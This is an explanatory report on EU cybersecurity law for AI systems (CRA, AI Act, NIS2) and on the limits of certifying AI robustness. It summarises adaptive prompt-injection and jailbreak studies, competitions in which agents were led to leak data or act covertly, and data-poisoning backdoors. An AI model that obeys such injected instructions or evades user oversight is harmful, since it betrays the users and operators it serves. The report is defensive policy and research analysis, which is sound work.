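Even on an optimistic schedule, a new AI scheme would come too late for the first providers. If the new law applied from mid-2027 and the Commission immediately requested an AI scheme, ENISA's draft would be due in mid-2028, months after Article 15 starts to apply to hiring systems in December 2027. Adding a protection profile for one kind of AI product to the EUCC could be quicker, because the scheme already exists, but somebody would first have to write the profile and agree on the tests.

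## How does AI security fit with the Cyber Resilience Act and other EU laws?

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the EU's 2024 security law for connected products, gives makers of high-risk AI systems another way to meet the AI Act's security requirements. This route doesn't require a certificate, but makers still have to address data poisoning and adversarial examples. Their customers in critical sectors have their own security duties under the NIS2 Directive or, in finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

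### What the CRA requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. A product includes any remote data processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs, such as the server that lets someone unlock a door remotely. The law would generally not cover a service that customers use only through a website, which is how many hiring systems work.

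The CRA requires manufacturers to ensure an "appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". It adds thirteen more specific requirements, which apply where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows they are relevant. A smart door lock, for example, must come without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must prevent unauthorised access, protect its data from disclosure and tampering, and collect no more data than it needs. Its basic functions should survive an attack. It should also offer attackers few ways in, limit the damage if they succeed, log relevant activity and let the owner delete all data.

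Other requirements cover vulnerabilities found after the sale. The manufacturer must keep a machine-readable list of the product's software components, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide security updates free of charge. It must do this for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for a shorter time.

Manufacturers can assess most products themselves. The CRA has stricter procedures for "important" products, which include smart door locks, biometric readers and malware scanners. The makers of these three can still assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards in full, but firewall makers need an outside assessment. For "critical" products, such as smartcards, the Commission may make an EU security certificate compulsory.

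### When meeting the CRA counts under the AI Act

Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the product meets the CRA's essential requirements, the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities as the CRA requires, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

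Because of the last condition, a manufacturer cannot use the CRA to avoid the AI Act's requirements. According to a recital, the manufacturer's risk assessment should also cover data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. The manufacturer mainly saves paperwork and must still meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

It is unclear how a declaration could demonstrate a level of protection, because the CRA's template covers little more than the product's name, the standards used and the details of any notified body. The evidence would have to be in the technical documentation, which authorities can request but customers normally cannot.

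The AI Act's assessment procedure usually covers the security requirements of both the AI Act and the CRA. For most high-risk uses, this procedure is internal control, in which the provider checks its own system. Legislators made an exception so that products the CRA classes as important or critical would not escape stricter examination. If the AI Act allows internal control for such a product but the CRA requires an outside assessment, the CRA's procedure applies to the CRA's security requirements and internal control applies to everything else.

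Companies have had little official help in combining the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission to clarify AI Act interplay with cyber rules for connected devices* that the Commission was preparing guidance on the subject. Such guidance was still only a possibility in April 2026, according to Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The Commission published its general guidance on the CRA on 27 July. This guidance is not binding, as the law firm Noerr notes in *EU Commission sets out details of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

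### Do rules for ordinary software reach attacks on AI?

The CRA's specific requirements are poorly suited to data poisoning. One of them protects a product's data against unauthorised manipulation, but a poisoned model may reach the customer exactly as the manufacturer built it, because the tampering happened before training. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities does not help if nobody knows about a backdoor created by poisoning. The list of components need only include the main software dependencies, so it could include a model but omit its training data.

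Two general duties offer more protection against poisoning. Manufacturers must take security risks into account during design, development and production, which is when poisoning happens. They must also exercise due diligence when they use other companies' components, which would include a pre-trained model.

The CRA defines a vulnerability broadly, as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A model that can be fooled by small changes to its input has such a susceptibility, even though access control does little against these adversarial examples.

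Read strictly, this broad definition would prevent anyone from selling a product built on a language model, because these models are well known to be susceptible to prompt injection. The CRA avoids that result by defining a vulnerability as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". A manufacturer could argue that an injection achieves nothing if the model cannot open files or send messages. If a requirement is incompatible with the nature of a product, the manufacturer may also explain why and address the risk in another way, for instance by restricting the product to trusted environments. The Joint Research Centre reads the AI Act in much the same way.

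The rules on updates suit AI less well. Manufacturers should, where technically feasible, supply security fixes separately from new functions. But retraining a model to fix a flaw can also change its other behaviour, and a customer cannot accept the fix without those changes. A filter in front of the model is easier to supply separately and usually quicker to build.

Poisoning and adversarial examples therefore fall under the CRA, but mostly through general duties. The CRA does not specify how many poisoned records a manufacturer should test for, or how large an alteration to an input it should expect.

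### The CRA's standards

The first European standard for the CRA came out on 18 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it sets out general principles for managing a product's security from design to decommissioning, and more than 30 other standards are in preparation. IBF Solutions (2026) identifies the standard as EN 40000-1-2, which passed formal approval in early October together with a companion standard on vocabulary. A draft on handling vulnerabilities, CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2026), completed its public enquiry in March.

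In August 2026, ETSI put 17 final draft standards up for approval, covering particular kinds of product such as operating systems, browsers, routers, antivirus software, smart home security systems and connected toys. The comment periods ended between mid-September and mid-November, and ETSI expected final versions by December. Harmonised standards are voluntary, although Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, writes that manufacturers will have to meet these ones. The features he mentions, including modern cryptography, secure default settings and updates after sale, are ordinary software security measures.

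The maker of an AI product may therefore need both the CRA's standards for conventional security and prEN 18282 for attacks on the model. None of these standards gives a presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites it.

The CRA will apply in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's requirements for the listed high-risk uses begin to apply, but its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability in its product must send a warning to a national incident response team and ENISA within 24 hours, and details within 72 hours. It must also send them a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the detailed notification.

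The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities would not have covered EchoLeak, because only researchers are known to have exploited that flaw. The attack on Cline's users is closer to what legislators had in mind, because an attacker used a flaw to install software without permission.

### An example: software that controls load on an electricity grid

The following company and its figures are invented. It sells software that an electricity network operator installs in its control room. One substation supplies a town and can carry 40 megawatts. On a cold evening, the town's homes need 34 megawatts, which leaves 6 megawatts, enough to charge about 850 electric cars at 7 kilowatts each. A model forecasts the homes' demand from meter readings, and the software switches chargers on and off to stay within the remaining capacity.

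An attacker gains control of some meters and lowers their readings slightly. The model now forecasts 31 megawatts, so the software allows 9 megawatts of charging. The real load reaches 43 megawatts, the substation's protection trips and the town loses power. The lowered readings are an adversarial example. If the attacker had falsified readings for months and the company had retrained the model on them, the attack would have been data poisoning.

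**The software company** is the manufacturer under the CRA and the provider under the AI Act. The AI Act treats the software as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, which seems likely because an error can black out a town. The company has to consider both attacks in its risk assessment. It might add a simple controller that ignores the forecast and stops all charging when a separate sensor at the substation measures 38 megawatts. The attacker could still fool the model, but could no longer overload the substation this way. The controller would help the company meet the CRA's requirement to limit the impact of incidents and, on the Joint Research Centre's reading, would also count towards Article 15 of the AI Act.

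This software can go on sale without an outside assessment because load control is not on the CRA's lists of important and critical products, so the AI Act's internal control applies. If the company built the same software into a smart meter gateway, the CRA would treat the gateway as critical, and its security would need an outside assessment or a certificate. The same attack could cause the same blackout in both cases. The CRA lists products by type, so it can leave out a product whose potential for harm depends on how a customer uses it.

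**The network operator** falls under NIS2, which covers 18 sectors, including energy. It must manage security risks to its networks, including risks from suppliers, and report significant incidents. The software's CE marking helps but is not enough, because the CRA's requirements rely on customers installing and maintaining products properly. An operator that connected the software to the office network could remove much of the protection the company built in.

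The CRA lets buyers demand more than the legal minimum. The operator's contract could require independent testers to attack the software with false meter readings before delivery. Member states may also set stricter requirements for products used by companies covered by NIS2.

The software company and the operator need to agree on updates. The CRA normally expects automatic security updates, but not in industrial environments where an update could disrupt operations. The software company must supply a fix promptly, and the operator then has to decide whether to install it at once or test it first while the vulnerability remains open.

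| Law | Who | Main security duties | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA | Software company | Assess risks, meet the essential requirements, supply updates, report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | EN 40000-1-2; an EUCC certificate for conventional functions |
| AI Act | Software company | Withstand attacks on the model, document the tests, state the level of security in the instructions | prEN 18282, once the Official Journal cites it |
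| AI Act | Operator | Follow the instructions and have competent staff oversee the system | The company's instructions for use |
| NIS2 | Operator | Manage risks to its networks and from its suppliers, report significant incidents | The company's CRA documentation; an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate |

Some of these duties overlap without causing much extra work. The software company may include its CRA risk assessment in its AI Act risk assessment, and the operator can use the results when it assesses its suppliers.

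Incident reporting involves more repetition. After the blackout, the software company would report to the incident response team and ENISA under the CRA, and the operator would report the same event under NIS2. The AI Act separately requires providers to report serious incidents. If the attacker had also copied households' meter readings, data protection law could require another report. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* also lists the EU's electricity rules, and notes that the laws require similar but not identical information on different schedules.

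### Medical devices and banks

The CRA does not apply to medical devices, which have their own EU rules. The maker of a tool that detects osteoporosis in X-rays, like the one in ENISA's use case, therefore cannot use Article 12 of the CRA to meet the AI Act's security requirements. It has to demonstrate compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act directly, and also meet the security requirements in the medical device rules. If those rules require a notified body to assess the tool, that body also examines the AI requirements, whereas the software that could black out a town does not need an outside assessment.

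The boundary between the CRA and medical device law depends on what the manufacturer says a product is for. A watch that monitors the wearer's pulse for fitness is an important product under the CRA. If the manufacturer sells it to diagnose heart disease, it becomes a medical device and the CRA no longer applies. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) explains that certain other health software, covered by the EU's health records law, the European Health Data Space, must meet the CRA's requirements but goes through the health data law's assessment procedure.

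A hospital that uses any of these products may itself fall under NIS2, since health is one of the sectors it covers. Similarly, a bank that buys software to score loan applicants may fall under DORA, which governs how financial firms manage their IT risks and suppliers. The documentation that the CRA requires should make it easier for both to check what they buy, when the CRA covers the product. The CRA doesn't cover the osteoporosis tool, so the hospital would have to ask for equivalent documents.

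### The July 2026 Action Plan

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mostly concerns AI as a tool for attackers and defenders. Its only sentence on data poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection says that companies must carefully assess and mitigate these risks in line with the AI Act. Article 15 of the Act does not name prompt injection, so the sentence is useful evidence that the Commission thinks the Act covers it, although a policy paper cannot settle the legal question.

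The plan's main commitment on evaluation is a European capacity for evaluating AI models, due in 2027. Most of the leading organisations that evaluate models before release are outside the EU, and the Commission wants some of that expertise in Europe. The evaluators would examine general-purpose models for systemic risks, including misuse in cyberattacks, and check whether the providers' safeguards work. According to a footnote, the new capacity "will not be a conformity assessment body", so it could not take over a notified body's work on the grid software.

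The Commission also planned to launch a secure testing platform, run by ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, in the last quarter of 2026. Operators of critical infrastructure could use it to try out AI for finding vulnerabilities or responding to attacks, partly in simulated networks. They would bring their own tools, pay their own costs and remain responsible for their test methods. The platform is not meant for checking general-purpose models against the AI Act. The network operator could use it to test how well an AI tool finds vulnerabilities in its control systems, but the platform's listed purposes do not include testing the load-control model's resistance to false readings.

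The Commission promises to promote G7 cooperation on standards and evaluation for advanced models. It also wants a review of the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, because AI now finds vulnerabilities faster. The plan contains no measure to speed up prEN 18282 or to create a certification scheme for AI. Some of the €200 million in research funding it mentions goes to the security of AI itself, which could eventually produce better defences and tests. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations. That is fair for companies, since the plan gives them no new duties, but the Commission and ENISA did set themselves deadlines.

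### Too many laws, or different risks?

The technology industry complains that these laws overlap. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE asks for one place to report incidents under NIS2, the CRA, DORA, the AI Act and two other laws. It also wants a single form and a common timetable, because companies now have to file updates before they know enough. In CircleID's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Regime*, the consultant Anthony Rutkowski considers the CRA unworkable and would replace it with a simpler law that relies more on existing standards.

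Defenders of the laws can reply that each covers a different risk. According to the CRA's recitals, earlier EU laws did not directly set mandatory requirements for the security of connected products. NIS2 concerns the organisations that use those products, while the AI Act also protects people affected by a system's decisions. In the grid example, neither company could take over the other's duties, because the software company cannot stop the operator from connecting a secure product to an insecure network, and the operator cannot inspect the training data.

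The reply is convincing for the duties to prevent attacks but much weaker for the duties to report them. The authorities need to know what happened to the substation, but they gain little from receiving several reports of the same incident.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports as part of its "digital omnibus" of simplifications. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the proposal would not change which companies fall under NIS2, how they must manage risks, or when they must report. The network operator would have the same deadlines but could send its reports through one portal. Financial firms doubt that this would simplify their duties much, according to *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting*.

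The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to adopt its own in February 2027. The two must then negotiate. A separate package from January 2026 contains the proposed new Cybersecurity Act and targeted amendments to NIS2. If the package's "cyber posture" certificates became law, the operator could use one as evidence of how it manages its own security, but would still have to find out whether false meter readings can make the software it has bought produce wrong results.

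## Can tests show that an AI system is secure enough to certify?

Tests can show how well an AI system resisted particular attacks on a particular date, but not that it will resist someone who studies it afterwards and tries something new. In studies from 2025 and 2026, many defences that had stopped nearly every attack in their designers' own tests failed once attackers adapted to them. A certificate can still be accurate and useful if the laboratory claims only what it observed.

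Examiners have three kinds of evidence. A mathematical guarantee covers every attack within a defined limit, including attacks nobody has thought of. In attack testing, people or programs try to defeat the system, and the examiner records how often they succeed and how much effort they need. In statistical sampling, the examiner estimates the system's overall failure rate from a limited number of tests.

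### Mathematical guarantees

For the door lock with four brightness values, the proof takes one line, because changing each value by up to 0.1 can't move the score by more than 0.4. A real network makes millions of calculations for each picture, and following every possible change through all of them soon becomes too slow.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for a method that doesn't require looking inside the network. Suppose the lock's camera photographs a stranger. The system makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. It then runs the model on all the copies and uses the most common answer. A burglar's small alteration has little effect because the noise is much larger.

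The answer stays the same for every alteration smaller than the radius

R = (s/2)(Q(pA) − Q(pB)).

Here, s is the noise level, pA is the probability that the model gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and pB is the probability that it gives the second most common answer. Q is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Q(p) with probability p. If s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then Q(pA) is about 2.33 and Q(pB) is about −2.33, so R is about 0.25 × 4.65, or 1.16.

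The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If black is 0 and white is 1, an attacker limited to an alteration of size 1.16 could change 100 values by about 30 levels each on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, or 1,000 values by about 9 levels each.

The proof considers the worst case. Altering the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues looked at all models that label 99 per cent of the copies around the original "stranger", and found the one that the shift would affect most. It is a very simple model with a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. Even this model still labels more than half of the copies "stranger" until the alteration reaches s × Q(0.99), which is again 1.16. Every other such model does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for networks of any design and size.

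Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the examiner must estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. If the model classifies all 300 copies in a sample as "stranger", pA is at least 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence. Testing more copies can make the examiner more confident, but never certain.

The noise also hides details that the model needs. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object. With little noise, the model classified about 67 per cent of the pictures correctly, and 49 per cent correctly with a guaranteed radius of 0.5. With the greater noise required for a radius of 3, it classified 44 per cent correctly, and 12 per cent correctly with that radius guaranteed.

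### What a guarantee leaves out

Researchers call such a prediction "certified", although no certification body is involved. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that this word can mislead users. The radius shows that the model's answer will stay the same, but the answer may still be wrong. For example, a lock that rejected everybody would have an unlimited radius. If a burglar has already fooled the lock with an altered picture, the calculation may also produce a radius for that wrong answer.

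The guarantee also covers only one way of measuring an alteration. If a burglar's patterned glasses change 2,000 pixel values by 100 brightness levels each, the total alteration is about 17.5, or fifteen times the radius in the example. Rotating a picture slightly can also change many pixels a great deal. The guarantee does not address backdoors or model theft.

Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the radii can avoid attacks that are sure to fail, so only trusted people should have access to them. They suspect that today's guarantees may provide more "security theater" than security. That is a fair criticism of a seller who advertises "certified robustness" without explaining it. But for an engineer who knows that attackers can make only small alterations, a guarantee rules out the success of every such alteration, which no number of failed attacks can do.

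Each radius applies to only one picture. A laboratory can report the share of its test pictures that have a large enough radius, but this does not guarantee a large enough radius for the pictures the lock takes of later visitors. The manufacturer could have the lock calculate the radius for each visitor's picture and stay shut if it is too small. The laboratory could then certify this rule, but the lock would be slower and turn away more residents.

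### How far guarantees reached by 2026

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built image models whose outputs can never change by more than their inputs do. An examiner can use the gap between a model's top two scores to calculate, without sampling, the radius within which its answer is guaranteed not to change. Their largest model, with two billion parameters, classified 41 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, and 22 per cent correctly with a guaranteed radius of 1. The best earlier model of this type in their comparison reached 14 per cent. Smoothing had already achieved 37 per cent in 2019, but its guarantee allows a small chance of error.

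*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a version of smoothing that is nearly ten times as fast as the standard method and gives guarantees for more pictures.

Other researchers write programs that try to prove a property of an existing network or find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, in which the largest network had 138 million parameters. One task used two small vision transformers, a type of image model related to language models, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The programs had to prove that changing every pixel value by at most one brightness level out of 255 would not change the model's answer. Even on unaltered images, these two models were right only about 60 per cent of the time.

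The contest rules also show that a proof can be wrong. Entrants earned 10 points for a correct result and lost 150 for an incorrect one. Computers round numbers, so a network's answer very close to a boundary can depend on the software that runs it. The organisers therefore fixed the software version for checking counterexamples. A laboratory that cited a proof on a certificate would also have to name the exact model file and software.

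Guarantees are hardest to obtain for language models. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the standard noise does not work on text, because an engineer can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly different. Researchers are adapting the method, and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a defence with a theoretical guarantee against jailbreaks. But a smoothing guarantee normally covers only changes up to a certain size from an original input, and a job applicant writes the whole CV, so there is no unmanipulated original to measure from.

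A guarantee and an attack test can support each other. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a system that looks for intruders in network traffic, and then attacks that system. The system resisted attacks more often than guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset, although the two figures do not count quite the same cases. The researchers rightly treat the attacks as a check on the guarantee, not a replacement for it, because a successful attack within the guaranteed radius would have shown an error in the calculation or the code.

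### What happens when attackers adapt

For most AI products, examiners have to rely mainly on attack tests. A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks, while in an adaptive test the attackers change their methods based on how the system responds.

Tests can overstate how robust an AI model is. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts how two researchers re-tested more than 50 defended image models with a stronger set of attacks and found that most were at least 10 percentage points less robust than they had seemed. Defences for language models have also failed under stronger attacks. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adaptive attackers in a 2025 study defeated all eight of the defences tested against indirect prompt injection, with success rates above 50 per cent.

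In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published a broader test of 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used three kinds of automated attack, which improved through repeated trials, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work and allowed the attackers plenty of computing power.

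Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Two defences that give the model extra instructions had let through as few as 1 per cent of a standard set of attacks, but they let through more than 95 per cent of the adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist injection, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The best of four filters that look for malicious text still let through 71 per cent of the attacks.

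Test results can depend on how much the attacker knows about the defence. The automated attack succeeded against a defence called MELON 76 per cent of the time without any information about how the defence worked, and 95 per cent of the time with a full description. A laboratory that kept the design secret from its testers would therefore have reported a better result for the same product.

The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, and that the most an evaluator can do is try hard to break it and fail. They did not study how much time and money a successful attack takes, which a certification body would want to know because a defence that falls only after days of expert work may be good enough for a gym door.

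### Competitions with prizes

A competition can bring together far more attackers than a laboratory could employ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with prizes of $171,800. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 language models acting as agents in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping or handling medical records. They tried to make the agents break their rules, for example by revealing private data.

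The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every kind of task. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions on average, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat.

The same competition can produce very different success rates. About 3 per cent of all attempts succeeded, but the average success rate per session was 12.7 per cent, and attackers eventually succeeded in 100 per cent of the tasks. A seller would choose the first figure, but the last is closer to the real risk for an employer worried about one determined applicant.

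Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one attempt per task, the attacks made the models break between 20 and 60 per cent of the rules tested. With ten attempts, this rose to close to 100 per cent for most models.

Defenders did better in a later competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

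Even a 0.5 per cent success rate is too high for some uses. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 tries. The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, and the participants did not seem to be running out of ideas when the competition ended.

The figures do not measure how often such attacks succeed in practice. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew what they had to make the agent do, advantages that real attackers often lack. They also spread their efforts unevenly. Successful attacks often failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model, which further complicates certification. A language model can respond differently to identical inputs, so a laboratory that tries each attack only once will miss some that work.

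### The same model with three different scores

By autumn 2026, the newest models resisted almost all the attacks collected in that competition. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the problem was solved or the attacks were too weak. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested four of Google's Gemini models and three models from other companies.

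Their test has 100 scenarios in which an agent performs a task for a user and reads text that an attacker has altered. The attacker tries to make it take one specific, unrelated action. A team of 16 AI agents shares notes and may make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The results for Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, depended on who attacked it and for how long:

| Model used by the attacker | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
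|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 66% |

A laboratory could have put any of these figures on a certificate and been correct. The older Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 11 per cent of scenarios in the first of these tests and 1 per cent in the last.

The test was harsh in some ways. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections around its models, and the actions they asked for were mostly harmless, so a model was less likely to detect the attack. They argue that harmless requests test whether a model follows the right person's instructions, and that an attacker can combine harmless steps into a harmful action. In a smaller test with the outside protections switched on, their attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, with at most 25 attempts per scenario. An existing attack program succeeded in only 2 of the same 80,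 so a laboratory that relied on it would have overestimated the product's security.

Two other studies suggest that defences outside the model resist attacks better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements for keeping secrets against an adaptive AI attacker. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that succeeded was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

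*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examines Progent, another defence that works outside the model. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack designed to get around it did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. The researchers tried only one such attack, which they wrote by hand, and they call the contrast with other defences suggestive rather than conclusive.

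An attack may fail because it is weak, even if the system is not secure. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injection, describes an attempt to test the method with a published adaptive attack program. In most cases the program never came close enough to success to learn anything, so it could not improve. The paper states that this is not evidence of a strong defence and leaves the results out. A certification body should expect its laboratories to treat uninformative tests the same way, and could ask them to show first that their attack works on an undefended system.

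### What 300 tests without a failure mean

The calculation for the 300 masks shown to the door lock works for any system. If a system passes all 300 tests, the laboratory can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no more than about 1 per cent, because a system that failed 1 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing them all.

When no test fails, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Thirty tests give a limit of about 10 per cent and 3,000 give 0.1 per cent. If some tests fail, the limit is higher. In the example where a company's software gave undeserved points to 8 of 500 manipulated CVs, the measured failure rate is 1.6 per cent, but the true rate could be almost 3 per cent.

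The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble the cases the system will meet in use. These assumptions are reasonable for accidents, such as rain or a dirty lens, if the laboratory runs the tests on randomly chosen days.

Attackers do not choose their methods at random. Suppose 300 CVs with hidden instructions all fail to fool the hiring software. The laboratory may then claim that instructions like those succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. If an applicant later finds a wording that works every time and posts it online, the success rate among people who copy it will be 100 per cent. The laboratory's calculation was correct, but it sampled from a different population of CVs.

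Kurakin and colleagues' results show the same thing with a real model. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the weaker attacker in all 100 scenarios, so the calculation would have put the failure rate at no more than 3 per cent. The stronger attacker succeeded in 13 per cent of the same scenarios with the same number of attempts. Testing the weaker attacker on more scenarios would have made the first estimate more precise, but no better at predicting the stronger attacker's success rate.

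Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because the examiner, not the attacker, generates the noise. The 300 noisy copies are therefore a random sample of all possible noisy copies, and the mathematics then covers every alteration within the radius.

Even if the measured failure rate is correct, the lock may give little protection against someone who can keep trying. A burglar with a 1 per cent chance of getting in on each attempt has a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once in 300 attempts. If the lock shuts down after five rejected faces, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. Such a limit may protect the owner better than halving the failure rate would. It is also easy to test and doesn't depend on the model.

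The 15,000 attacks on the output filter would give a limit of 0.02 per cent if they were independent and representative of what other attackers would try. They were neither, because one program generated them all and learned as it went. The filter's code gives a better reason for confidence, because an examiner can read it and work out what the filter will block.

### Should anyone trust a certified system?

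Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019) raised a more basic objection to certifying AI before most of these experiments took place. *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* discusses AI that defends computer networks, but their reasoning applies more widely. They define trust as handing over a task with little or no control over how it is done, and reliance as handing over a task while keeping some control, including the power to stop it.

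They argue that trust is justified only if one can judge how likely the other party is to behave as expected. Nobody can judge this well enough for AI systems. There are too many possible altered inputs to test, and a good record does not predict how a system will respond to a new attack. The system may even contain a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. They conclude that standards and certificates meant to create trust are risky, because people who trust a system stop watching it.

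Taddeo and her colleagues still want people to use AI for cybersecurity tasks, under three conditions. Suppliers should develop models and manage training data in-house, train the system against simulated attacks, and monitor it continuously by comparing it with a clone, an identical copy kept in a controlled environment. The supplier regularly attacks the clone to learn how the system normally behaves, and any difference in the behaviour of the system in use raises an alarm. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *New approach needed for defining AI standards in cybersecurity, say Oxford academics* (2019), presents this as an alternative to the current approach to certification. Taddeo's later *On the Risks of Trusting Artificial Intelligence* (2021) considers how people can rely on AI when trust is not justified but using it is still worthwhile.

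One reply is that a certificate need not require trust in this sense. A bank that buys a certified payment terminal still watches for fraud. Holders of an EUCC certificate must look out for new vulnerabilities, and the certification body can withdraw the certificate. The argument is therefore a better reason to change how people use certificates than to abolish them.

Mathematical guarantees partly answer the claim that there are too many inputs to test. With smoothing, an examiner covers every alteration within the radius without testing each one. The claim still holds for larger alterations and for almost all text.

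The three conditions also have weaknesses. Few companies can develop a large language model in-house, so the firm with the hiring software could not meet the first. Taddeo and colleagues accept that smaller businesses may adopt the conditions only in part, and insist on all three only for national security and defence. Training against attacks also helps less than they hoped, at least when the attacks are fixed in advance. The model that went from 2 to 96 per cent in Nasr and colleagues' tests had received such training. Taddeo and colleagues had warned that the benefit depends on how good the simulated attacker is.

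Comparing the system with its clone would reveal tampering that happened after the copy was made. But if the original contained a backdoor from the start, the clone would have it too, and both would behave the same way. An altered face would also fool both. Taddeo and colleagues suggest that in the best-protected systems any difference could raise an alarm, but language models can give different answers to the same question, so the alarm would often go off when nobody had tampered with the system.

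These objections do not undermine the case for continuous monitoring, which does not depend on the clone. An operator who notices 150 strange CVs from one address can block the sender before a later one succeeds. Monitoring will still miss an attacker who practised elsewhere and succeeds on the first try.

### Claims that a certificate could support

A laboratory can support the claim that a particular version of a system resisted named attacks, at a stated level of effort, on a stated date. For the claim to be useful, the laboratory has to report who the attackers were, what they knew, how many attempts they had, which protections were on and what counted as a successful attack.

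For the hiring software, such a statement might read, with invented figures: "In November 2026, we tested version 4.2 with all its filters switched on. Four specialists, who had the system's own instructions and an automated attack program, hid instructions in CVs for 100 jobs, with 300 attempts per job. For 9 jobs, they raised a CV's score by more than five points. They never gained access to another applicant's file." An employer could use such a statement to decide whether a recruiter should read every CV.

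The sentence about other applicants' files could become a general claim, like those in an EUCC security target, if the laboratory has also checked the model's access rights. For an image model, the laboratory could certify that a given share of test pictures had a guaranteed radius of at least 1, and state its confidence in the calculation.

No test could support a claim that the product is "secure against prompt injection" or that attacks on it will succeed less than 1 per cent of the time in future. Certification bodies should refuse such wording even if the product passes every test.

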